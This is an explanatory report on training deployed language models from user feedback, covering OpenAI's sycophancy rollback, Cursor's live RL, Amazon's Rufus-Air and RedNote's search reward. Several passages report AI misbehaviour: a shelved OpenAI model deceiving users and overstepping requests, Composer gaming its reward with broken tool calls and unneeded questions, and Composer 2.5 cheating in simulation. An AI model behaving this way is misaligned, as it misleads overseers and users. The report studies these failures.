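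Flattery is harder to filter out than mentions of goblins, because a word search would miss most of it. If answers from a sycophantic model entered a later SFT set, a team would need a reliable grader to find them. The simplest precaution is to exclude a withdrawn model's outputs from later training, along with the thumbs-ups they received.

The goblin mentions mattered far less to users and harmed nobody. But any trait that a reward slightly overvalues can enter a model the same way, including traits that are harder to notice.

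### Behaviour tests as a condition of release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It said it would do so based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates and their known limitations. In its first post, it had also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the feedback it uses. This promise is harder to keep because an A/B test that runs for a few days can't measure long-term satisfaction.

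OpenAI's later record is mixed but mostly favourable. In the system card for GPT-5, the safety document that accompanies a major release, OpenAI lists "minimizing sycophancy" among the model's significant advances. OpenAI later released GPT-5.5 with a behavioural quirk that staff had already spotted. This was reasonable because the quirk was harmless and could be patched, but it means that OpenAI weighs how serious a fault is and does not block a launch over every one.

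By September 2026 OpenAI was testing behaviour much more extensively. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users, and behaves differently when it is being evaluated. No heading in its alignment chapter mentions sycophancy, though the health chapter includes mental-health tests with simulated users. Before the release, OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model.

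Such a simulation uses realistic work instead of prompts written for a test, and it might well have revealed the goblins, which appeared often in Codex. It would be less likely to catch the problem of April 2025, because staff coding tasks include few requests for deeply personal advice. OpenAI said one of the main lessons of that episode was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for such advice.

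OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, confirmed on 28 September 2026, is the strongest evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them. OpenAI gave up a release planned for October, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement at working without human help.

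This outcome differs from 2025, when OpenAI launched a model that users liked despite its testers' doubts. The promises made after the GPT-4o rollback may not explain the difference. An agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions can do damage that a flattering chatbot can't, and a company might well have held it back without any new policy. The 2025 list of faults that would block a release included both deception and personality, but this case doesn't show whether flattery alone would stop a release that users enjoyed in testing.

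It is also unclear where OpenAI sets the standard. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 even though, according to its system card, the model was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in tests on coding tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after releasing GPT-5.6.

The tests have moved earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places alignment testing at the stage when OpenAI staff start using a model, before the company considers a public launch. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses the problem that models may recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, and the *GPT-6.2 System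 Card* (2026) has a separate section on deception.

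## Cursor: a new checkpoint as often as every five hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, derives the reward for its Composer agent from users' behaviour. This goes further than Meta, which kept predicted user reactions out of reinforcement learning for its characters, and OpenAI, which withdrew a ChatGPT update after adding users' ratings to the reward. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits a programmer's code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor deploys a checkpoint, observes how people respond and trains on those responses. The account includes no step in which annotators compare pairs of answers. Cursor can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

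### Code completion came first

Cursor first used the method for Tab, a small, fast model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data on which suggestions people accept.

Often nobody can predict what a programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting. To reduce such distractions, GitHub's Copilot in 2022 used a separate filter that scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and blocked those that scored below 15%. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain instead trained the model itself to show nothing when a suggestion would probably fail.

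In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the best policy shows a suggestion in exactly those cases. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

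The update follows from a result called the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of the average reward = average of [ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a|s) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, and R is the reward. The gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters. The formula holds only if the actions come from the policy being trained, so the data are out of date after one update. Developers can use PPO to take a few steps on each batch, but Cursor deployed each new checkpoint and collected fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

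Cursor released the resulting model in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, people accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones. If the old accept rate was 30%, for every 100 suggestions the old model showed, the new one would show 79, of which people would still accept about 30 but reject only 49 instead of 70.

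Acceptance is a limited measure of quality. GitHub optimised the original Copilot for it, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company began to optimise also for the number of characters that people accept and keep. Cursor likewise measures whether Composer's edits stay in the code.

### Training before users see the model

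Live feedback can't train an agent from scratch. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that people won't use a bad model, so they won't give it feedback.

Composer 2, from March 2026, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes further pretraining, mostly on code, then a short SFT phase on coding tasks. Reinforcement learning followed in simulated Cursor sessions, with a reward for correct, concise and well-engineered code. Cursor does not name the base model of Composer 1.5, the version in its published live test.

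The algorithm resembles GRPO, but Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so trivial differences between equally correct attempts stay small. Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort:

C(x) = [ (1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1 ] / [ k(1 − q) ]

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model used, and k and q set the curve's shape. With k at 1 and q at 0.5, raising x from 0 to 3 adds 2 points to the penalty, and raising it from 3 to 8 adds another 2. The penalty for extra work is therefore steepest on easy tasks, where users notice the delay.

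On CursorBench, a set of tasks from sessions by the company's own engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Training in simulation can evidently improve a model a lot. Jackson and colleagues argue that the weak point of simulation is the user, because the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than a computer. Cassano adds that models can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently in it.

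### One cycle

Cursor's software records what people do with the current checkpoint's answers. The team collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. Users get the new checkpoint through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.

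Jackson and colleagues say only that part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes. Daily Dose of DS, which publishes a course on reinforcement learning, suggests that the signals include whether a user keeps an edit or sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Cassano declined to describe the reward for Composer 2.

The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. With a slower cycle, the team would have to either wait for new data or keep training on old data. Jackson and colleagues warn that reusing old data would make training harder and increase the risk of overoptimisation.

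Even on-policy rewards are noisy. In simulation, a model might attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so GRPO can compare each attempt with the group's average. A live request produces only one attempt, so a bad reaction may mean that the answer was poor, the task was hard or the user was impatient.

Large batches average out some of this noise. Suppose a change in behaviour raises the chance of a good reaction from 80% to 81%. A single reaction, scored 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is 40 times the improvement. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of reactions, so averaging about 1,600 reactions brings the error down to the size of the improvement, and averaging 160,000 brings it down to a tenth of that.

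Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient" because each step is very large and GPUs sit idle while the team waits for data. Simulated training avoids most of the waiting by generating answers and updating the model at the same time. A failed attempt in simulation also wastes only computing time, whereas a live one can annoy a customer.

Releasing checkpoints this often also leaves less time for testing. Meta gave each new version a week of live tests, but at one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor would release 33 in that time. If each one made 0.5% fewer edits than the last, a change that a regression test could easily miss, the number of edits would fall by about 15% in a week. As with ChatGPT's goblins, only a comparison with a fixed older model would show the decline. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which re-creates the loop for code completion with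 open-source software, puts an A/B test of the accept rate before deployment.

### The live test of Composer 1.5

Cursor tested the effect of its live training on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test in Auto.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or test length. They also don't explain how long an edit had to stay in the code, how they identified dissatisfaction, or whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points.

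The measures resemble the reward, as in OpenAI's A/B test before the sycophancy update. This is probably a greater concern than random variation, because so many people use the product. If 80% of edits originally stayed and the increase is relative, the new rate would be 81.8%. A test would need about 7,300 edits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or more if many came from the same users.

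### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer exploited at least two faults in its reward during training. The first involved tool calls, such as a request to read a file. The team originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Training can produce these broken calls without any intention, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and valid attempts at some kind of task succeed 20% of the time. Valid attempts then average −0.6, so training makes them less likely. If examples with broken calls are discarded, they have no effect on the update, so broken calls can gain the probability that valid attempts lose. The team fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative.

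In long sessions, a penalty at the end does little to correct a single mistake, because one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method. The team inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, where the error occurred and records how it changes the model's probabilities. They then train the model to produce the same probabilities without the hint. This is close to Anthropic's context distillation, but applied to a single turn.

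The second fault was that Composer couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants some of these questions, since many requests are ambiguous. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but the team had chosen the point at which doing nothing earns more reward than acting. For Composer, "the incentive never reverses", and without a fix the share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, but has not published the old formula or the new one.

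Avoiding edits could also have improved the results of the live test. Suppose that 80 of 100 requests lead to routine edits, of which 90% stay in the code, and the other 20 lead to risky edits, of which 40% stay. Overall, 80% of edits stay. If the model asks a question instead of editing in all 20 risky cases, the figure rises to 90%, although the remaining edits are no better and eight useful ones are missing. Questions are also quick to write, and the user's next message is likely to be an answer instead of a complaint. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many edits each group received, so readers can't rule this out.

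### Do real users make such faults easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its developers want, but also makes hacks less likely to go unnoticed. In simulation, a hack just earns a higher score, whereas real users want working code and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

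This argument is persuasive for faults that users notice immediately, such as a program that doesn't run, because the programmer will probably complain or delete the edit. But Composer's two faults offer it little support. Users' annoyance at broken tool calls couldn't lower the reward while the team was discarding those examples. The team found that Composer was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code, which the team could also have done in simulation.

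Cursor has caught Composer 2.5 cheating in simulation. One kind of task was to rebuild a feature that another agent had deleted. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring tools, without involving users.

The argument also holds only if, as Jackson and colleagues say, the reward "truly captures what users want". A programmer may keep an edit with a security hole because it passes the available tests, or accept a mediocre one because fixing it would take too long. Both would count as successes. People who give up and switch to another tool send no dissatisfied follow-up. User satisfaction can therefore hide a fault, much as approval of flattering answers did in ChatGPT.

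A very short cycle makes this problem worse. Cursor typically gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a hidden bug may take three weeks to appear. By then the company could have released a hundred newer checkpoints, and the late feedback would be badly outdated as training data. Fast training therefore favours qualities that users can judge quickly. Cursor could still use late feedback for evaluation, by checking how many edits survive a month or asking experts to review a sample of accepted ones.

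Another option is to learn from users first and then train in simulation. Feng, Ling and colleagues did this for a bug-finding agent at Cognition, a rival of Cursor (*Introducing SWE-Check*, 2026). They recorded how long employees waited before switching away from an early version, then set the penalty for each response time according to the share who would have left by then. They added this penalty only after training the model to find bugs, because training for speed and bug-finding together from the start could produce fast but shallow analysis. This method avoids experimenting on live users during training, but the penalty reflects the patience of one group of employees at one time.

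### Longer tasks and new models

A five-hour cycle suits an agent whose users respond quickly. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, people will return only every few hours or less often, and will give less frequent but clearer feedback because it will concern a finished result. Cassano said that Cursor was still shortening the cycle while it looked for stable settings, but would eventually have to lengthen it. The team is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. These would have fewer users, so gathering a large enough batch would take longer.

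On 14 August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it. The company presented the model as an early result of their joint work. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a more conventional pipeline, in which the developers used Grok 4.5 to generate new SFT data, filtered it with model-based checks, and then ran reinforcement learning on a wide range of agentic tasks. It doesn't mention training on live users.

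Composer 2.5 was still in service on 5 November, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a fault affecting it. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build at the end of that month and kept the software that runs its agent. It is unclear whether the live updates continue under the new name.

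## Shopping and search assistants: Amazon's Rufus-Air and RedNote's AI search

Cursor took its reward from its own users' reactions. Two teams that published work on shopping and search assistants in 2026 trained without that signal. Amazon researchers trained Rufus-Air, which shares a name with the company's shopping assistant, against a reward model that another company had released. Rufus-Air is a published recipe, and its training used no data from Amazon's shoppers. At RedNote, a Chinese social media app that people also search for advice, researchers had a general-purpose model score answers against RedNote's own criteria, and RedNote tested the result on live users.

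### Eight stages, with RLHF last

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rufus-Air* how they trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. Each training stage starts from the checkpoint from the previous stage.

SFT came first, with about 9 million examples from 17 public datasets. Other companies' models, such as DeepSeek-R1, had written many of the answers, so the team needed neither annotators nor a teacher model of its own. The SFT model already beat the official post-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air by 24 points on IFBench, a test of following checkable instructions, though it was 6 points behind on the science test GPQA. SFT also used the most compute of any step the team could account for, about 13 days on 64 eight-GPU machines. Test scores levelled off within the first pass through the data, and reinforcement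 learning started from a checkpoint about halfway through the run, so the second half contributed nothing to the final model.

Seven stages of reinforcement learning followed. The table gives one benchmark for each, in percent.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs that check answers | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Tests that run the code | LiveCodeBench v6, contest problems | 68.6 | 75.9 |
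| Instruction following | Programs and a language model, working through a list of requirements | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General agent | Check on the final state of a simulated system | Tau2-Retail, simulated customer service | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Software tests | SWE-bench Verified, real bug reports | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | Language model comparing the answer with a reference | BrowseComp, hard-to-find facts | 34.2 | 37.2 |
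| RLHF | Borrowed reward model | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |

Later stages can undo earlier gains because all stages change the same parameters. The final model scored 65.6 on SWE-bench Verified, the same score as at the start of the coding-agent stage.

The team ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy could exploit the reward. Programs that check mathematics are hard to exploit, so they came early. RLHF came last because it relies on a learned reward model, which is much easier to exploit, and a late start limited the time in which it could cause harm. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) instead puts RLHF first among the reinforcement learning stages. Later stages could then repair any harm from RLHF, but they may also weaken the style it taught. Chang and colleagues report that their order worked but don't claim it is the best.

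### A downloaded reward model

The team used RLHF because answers had grown longer during training without becoming more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. It used an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and did not pay for new labels. Other teams can therefore reproduce this stage, like the rest of the recipe, from public parts.

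The preference data for that reward model came from more than 40 public sources. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained on the 26 million that passed their checks. Annotators verified a small set using search engines and other tools. Over eight rounds, the team then trained a reward model, looked for its mistakes and pulled similar pairs from the pool for labelling. They pulled eight pairs for each mistake, four for each correct prediction made with 60% confidence, and one for each correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Language models labelled these pairs, guided by similar examples that people had labelled.

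This produced about a million pairs. Only language models and reward models checked the remaining tens of millions. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model picks the preferred answer 70.6% of the time on a benchmark of human preferences.

Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers instead of a fixed set of pairs. The prompts they eventually used come from HH-RLHF, the data Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant, in which the answers average fewer than 80 tokens. DPO on those pairs would have taught Rufus-Air to prefer one short, old answer to another, when it would probably have written neither. The drawback of their choice is that training did not use the human labels attached to the pairs. The team reports no DPO run, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

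### Three sets of prompts

The team considered three public datasets as sources of prompts. It removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers and scored the rest with the reward model.

| Dataset | Usable pairs | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected | Average tokens, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
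| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

HelpSteer3 did poorly in training, even though the reward model separates its preferred and rejected answers by the widest margin in the table. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Telling two stored answers apart is evidently a different task from ranking several answers from one strong policy. Training on HH-RLHF also hurt coding and instruction following at first, but the team filtered it and used it for the final run. Chang and colleagues report no training result for the Arena prompts, so the comparison is incomplete.

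Prompts with complicated instructions were also unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer met every condition. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same weakness by testing whether reward models could pick the one good answer out of four. The reward model used here did so 96% of the time when the other three answers were off topic, but only 50% of the time when the prompt set a precise condition, such as avoiding a particular letter.

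*Nemotron-Cascade* reports similar trouble. Prompts unfamiliar to its reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the RLHF prompts came from the reward model's training data. They excluded maths prompts, which had lowered a competition score by 2% when used in this stage.

### The length penalty

Rufus-Air's reward is the raw score with a linear penalty for over-long answers. The penalty applies only to positive scores. If it is 2 points, a long answer that scores 9 drops to 7, below a shorter answer that scores 8. But a long answer that scores −3 keeps its score and still ranks above a shorter one at −4.

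Chang and colleagues don't give the formula or explain the exemption. If the penalty multiplies the score by a fraction, the exemption makes sense, because cutting a long answer's score of −3 by a fifth would raise it to −2.4 and reward length. But Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding 10 points to every score would leave the preferences between answers the same while changing how many answers the penalty affects.

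### What RLHF added to Rufus-Air

The final model trained with RLHF for only about 30 rounds of 768 prompts, with five answers to each, so it used less than a third of the available prompts. Its win rate against an early version of GPT-4 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The other scores reported for this stage changed by at most 1.3 points.

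These gains are large for a stage that takes little compute, but they may be slightly overstated, because the team also monitored the reward on Arena-Hard prompts during training and doesn't explain how it chose the checkpoint. Even after RLHF, the official GLM-4.5-Air release scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%. Chang and colleagues publish no safety score, although harmlessness was one of the stage's aims.

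Other evidence supports keeping a reward model in the pipeline. In experiments with small models, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training against a program that checks answers improved performance on open-ended tasks only up to a plateau, whatever the prompts, and that further gains required a reward model. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model also did nearly as well on maths and code tasks as training on maths did, so the two kinds of training may overlap more than Amazon's long sequence implies.

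Nothing published shows that Rufus-Air serves shoppers. Chang and colleagues do not mention a deployment, and Amazon does not mention Rufus-Air in its description of the live assistant, which it renamed Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026. Amazon says the assistant sends each question to one of several models, including Claude Sonnet, Amazon Nova and a custom model that draws on the product catalogue and customer reviews.

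### RedNote's twenty criteria

RedNote's search assistant answers questions using users' posts, web pages and real-time tools. One model works out what the person wants, selects the evidence and writes the answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it SearchLLM in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model that was already post-trained, on the company's own data. This SFT model was the production version they set out to improve.

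In one example, about a succulent with bumps on its leaves, the SFT model correctly identified the disease as anthracnose but attributed it to bacteria and suggested antibiotics. Anthracnose is a fungal disease, so the treatment would have failed. A single quality score can miss this kind of mistake because the rest of the answer was fluent and well organised.

The team therefore split the reward into 20 criteria in two layers.

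| Layer | Group | Criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom line | Hallucination | 4 | Invented claims, wrong background knowledge, answering without evidence |
| Bottom line | Basic quality | 3 | Gibberish, contradictions within or between turns |
| Bottom line | Format | 2 | Structure and length |
| Behaviour | Query | 2 | Answering the question asked, sound planning |
| Behaviour | Evidence | 5 | Useful, relevant and varied sources without strong conflicts |
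| Behaviour | Richness | 1 | Variety of claims |
| Behaviour | Usability | 3 | Main answer first, little padding or repetition |

Simple rules check format and length, and DeepSeek-R1 judges the other 18 criteria. This judging takes so much compute that 16 of the 18 machines in the experiments ran the reward system. By comparison, Rufus-Air's RLHF stage needed one machine for its reward model and eight for everything else.

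RedNote calibrated the judges on 40,000 examples from its search logs. One group of experts scored answers as a user would, without seeing the judge's reasoning. Another group saw the reasoning and the cited evidence, which makes plausible errors easier to catch but can also bias people toward agreeing with the judge. Senior experts settled the cases where the groups differed. On 2,800 pairs of answers, the finished system matched the experts' ranking about 86% of the time, compared with 71% for a single model trained to reason before scoring.

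### A gate instead of a sum

A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion compensate for a low score on another. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the two layers. With m bottom-line scores s₁ to s_m, each between 0 and 1, the reward is

R = B × U, where B = [ (s₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (s_m + δ)/(1 + δ) ]^(1/m)

U is the weighted average of the behaviour scores. B is a geometric mean, which falls sharply when any one score is near zero. The constant δ, set at 0.01, keeps the calculation stable when a score is zero.

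Suppose two people ask about succulents that have the same disease. One gets a correct but plain answer, and the other gets a polished answer that wrongly names bacteria as the cause. Each answer gets five equally weighted scores, one for facts, one for format and three for style, which are added together.

| Answer | Facts | Format | Each style score | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
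| Correct, plain | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, polished | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.09 |

The wrong answer scores higher with the sum, but the gate puts the correct one well ahead. Tripling the weight on facts would also fix this example, giving the correct answer 0.79 and the wrong one 0.53. But each new style criterion raises the score a polished answer can get, so the team would have to keep adjusting the weights.

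The gate also weakens as the bottom line includes more criteria, and RedNote lists nine. If an answer fails one completely and passes the other eight, B is 0.60, and the polished answer would score 0.54 and win again. A serious factual error may fail several criteria, since four of the nine concern hallucination. With three failures, B drops to 0.21. Still, Wu and colleagues call these constraints non-negotiable, yet a geometric mean over nine scores lets high scores partly offset a failure. Taking the lowest score instead of the mean would be stricter, as was Meta's rule for Llama 2, which ignored helpfulness when the safety score fell below a threshold.

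GRPO also limits the gate's effect. If all 16 answers to a query contain the same error, the gate multiplies every reward by the same factor, which cancels out when GRPO rescales the group's rewards. The policy still learns style from that group, but it can learn to avoid the error only if at least one answer doesn't contain it.

### Training curves and offline scores

Wu and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of reward from the same SFT checkpoint. Early in the baseline runs, richness and conciseness conflicted because answers became wordier as they covered more. The weighted sum reduced this conflict, but the policy sometimes gave up bottom-line quality for small gains elsewhere. With the gate, the bottom-line scores rose first and stayed high, and richness and diversity improved afterwards.

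The formula explains this order. In the example, correcting the fact in the polished answer raises the reward from 0.09 to 0.90, while perfecting the style raises it only to 0.10. Once the facts are right, only better style can raise the reward further.

The final averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, show a smaller difference than the curves suggest.

| Group | SFT | DPO | Weighted sum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
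| Hallucination | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Basic quality | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Format | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Query | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Evidence | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Richness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Usability | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Wu and colleagues write that the weighted sum improved behaviour at the expense of the bottom line. But in these averages it beat SFT on every measure, including hallucination. The gate's clearest advantage is in the use of evidence, which is part of the behaviour layer. The scores came from the reward system used in training, so they favour policies trained on its rewards. As a more independent check, human experts compared answers to 1,000 queries without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the gated model to the baselines they saw.

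### A live test of RL against SFT alone

RedNote then gave the gated model 10% of live traffic and compared it with the SFT model over the same period. The new model had started from an SFT checkpoint, so the comparison is close to a direct test of what reinforcement learning adds for real users.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid consumption rate | Share of sessions in which the user stays on the answer for more than 5 seconds | +1.03% |
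| Re-search rate | How often the user rewords the query right after seeing the answer | −2.81% |
| Skip rate | Share of sessions in which the user scrolls past within 1.5 seconds | Fell |
| Bad case rate | Share of answers with severe errors or safety problems, from a daily human audit of samples | Stayed minimal |

Wu and colleagues report that the changes are statistically significant, with a margin of error for valid consumption typically within 0.1 percentage points. The changes are relative, so if people previously stayed for 5 seconds in half of all sessions, they now did so in about 50.5%. This effect is modest compared with the offline gains, but it matters on a service with more than 150 million page views a day. The team also reports that the model did well in a few subject areas they had left out of the training data.

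The drop in repeated searches is the more convincing result, since people who search again probably didn't get what they needed. Five seconds of reading is weak evidence that an answer was useful, because people can spend that long on a long or confusing answer as easily as on a good one. None of the three behavioural measures would detect the antibiotics advice, because its reader would have had no reason to search again. RedNote depends on the audit to catch errors like that. The reward contained no clicks or reading times, so the policy, unlike OpenAI's flattering model, was not trained directly on the measures used to test it. The team doesn't report how long the test ran or publish a live result for the weighted sum.

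### What a borrowed judge doesn't know

A reward model trained on public comparisons has no information about what a particular shop's customers prefer, such as whether they want two suggestions or ten, or the price before the description. A policy trained against that reward model may get better at general chat but worse at the product, without any general benchmark showing the decline.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) found that models trained on answers from a forum for engineers often replied to cooking questions with an engineer's rigour. General-purpose judges rated these replies as helpful. The researchers noticed the problem only when they read the answers, and then measured it with an evaluation designed for cooking questions.

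Using an existing reward model also carries a technical risk. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on one 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 different reward models. Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different model line than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the reward models with the best benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. They advise copying the recipe of a good reward model to train one's own, instead of using the finished checkpoint.

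Amazon paired a Qwen-based reward model with a GLM policy despite the warning against such mismatches, and its win rates still rose, so a mismatch doesn't always ruin a run. The PPO experiments may also have shown smaller gains because they mostly measured skills with right answers, while Amazon measured open-ended chat.

Borrowing a reward model also means that Amazon doesn't control when it is updated. Skywork's model was more than a year old when the Rufus-Air paper came out. Reward models for Meta's character chats went out of date within a month. General chat may change more slowly, but a shop's catalogue and customers do change. If Skywork never trains a successor, or trains one that scores responses differently, Amazon can only accept that or start collecting labels. However, a published checkpoint doesn't change without warning, so a team can use it to compare this year's policy with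 last year's.

RedNote also uses an outside model, DeepSeek-R1, as its judge, but it is in a stronger position because it wrote the criteria and its experts supplied the labels. If users come to want shorter answers, the team can rewrite one criterion and check the judge against new examples. If it replaced DeepSeek-R1, it would have to repeat the calibration.

A business with few resources might build preference data from its own records. Wang and Ge (2026) did this for replies to hotel reviews in an academic study, *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*. They treated each manager's real reply as the preferred answer, had GPT-4 write a worse one, and trained a model using SFT followed by a variant of DPO. The model won 71.8% of human comparisons overall. The pairs cost little, but they record what managers wrote, not which replies guests liked.

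### Refreshing

Chang and colleagues describe a single pass through the eight stages with a fixed reward model, and do not report any later updates. A team using their recipe for a live product would have to decide when to repeat RLHF and whose preferences to use.

Wu and colleagues describe how RedNote updates its judges, but not how often, and they don't report a second round of training for the policy. A new version of the reward system must do no worse than the old one on a fixed set of test cases, then run stably in a "shadow run" in the production environment. The fixed test catches accidental damage, but if RedNote changed its view of a good answer, a correctly updated judge could fail until someone relabelled the affected cases.

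RedNote already has data for another round. The 500,000 queries used in reinforcement learning are a mix of random traffic and queries that led to complaints, and the examples used to calibrate the judges include past failures. Both collections can grow as people use the product, though RedNote's experts would still have to make any new judgments of quality.

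## Experiments on how to refresh: which data, which reward model, which starting point

A company that refreshes a live model usually changes the data, the reward model and the training settings together, so its results rarely show which change helped. Researchers can vary one choice at a time in simulation, where a large, fixed reward model stands in for the human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

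R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

where α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

The same curve fits DPO and related methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. A team that drops the separate reward model therefore still faces overoptimisation.

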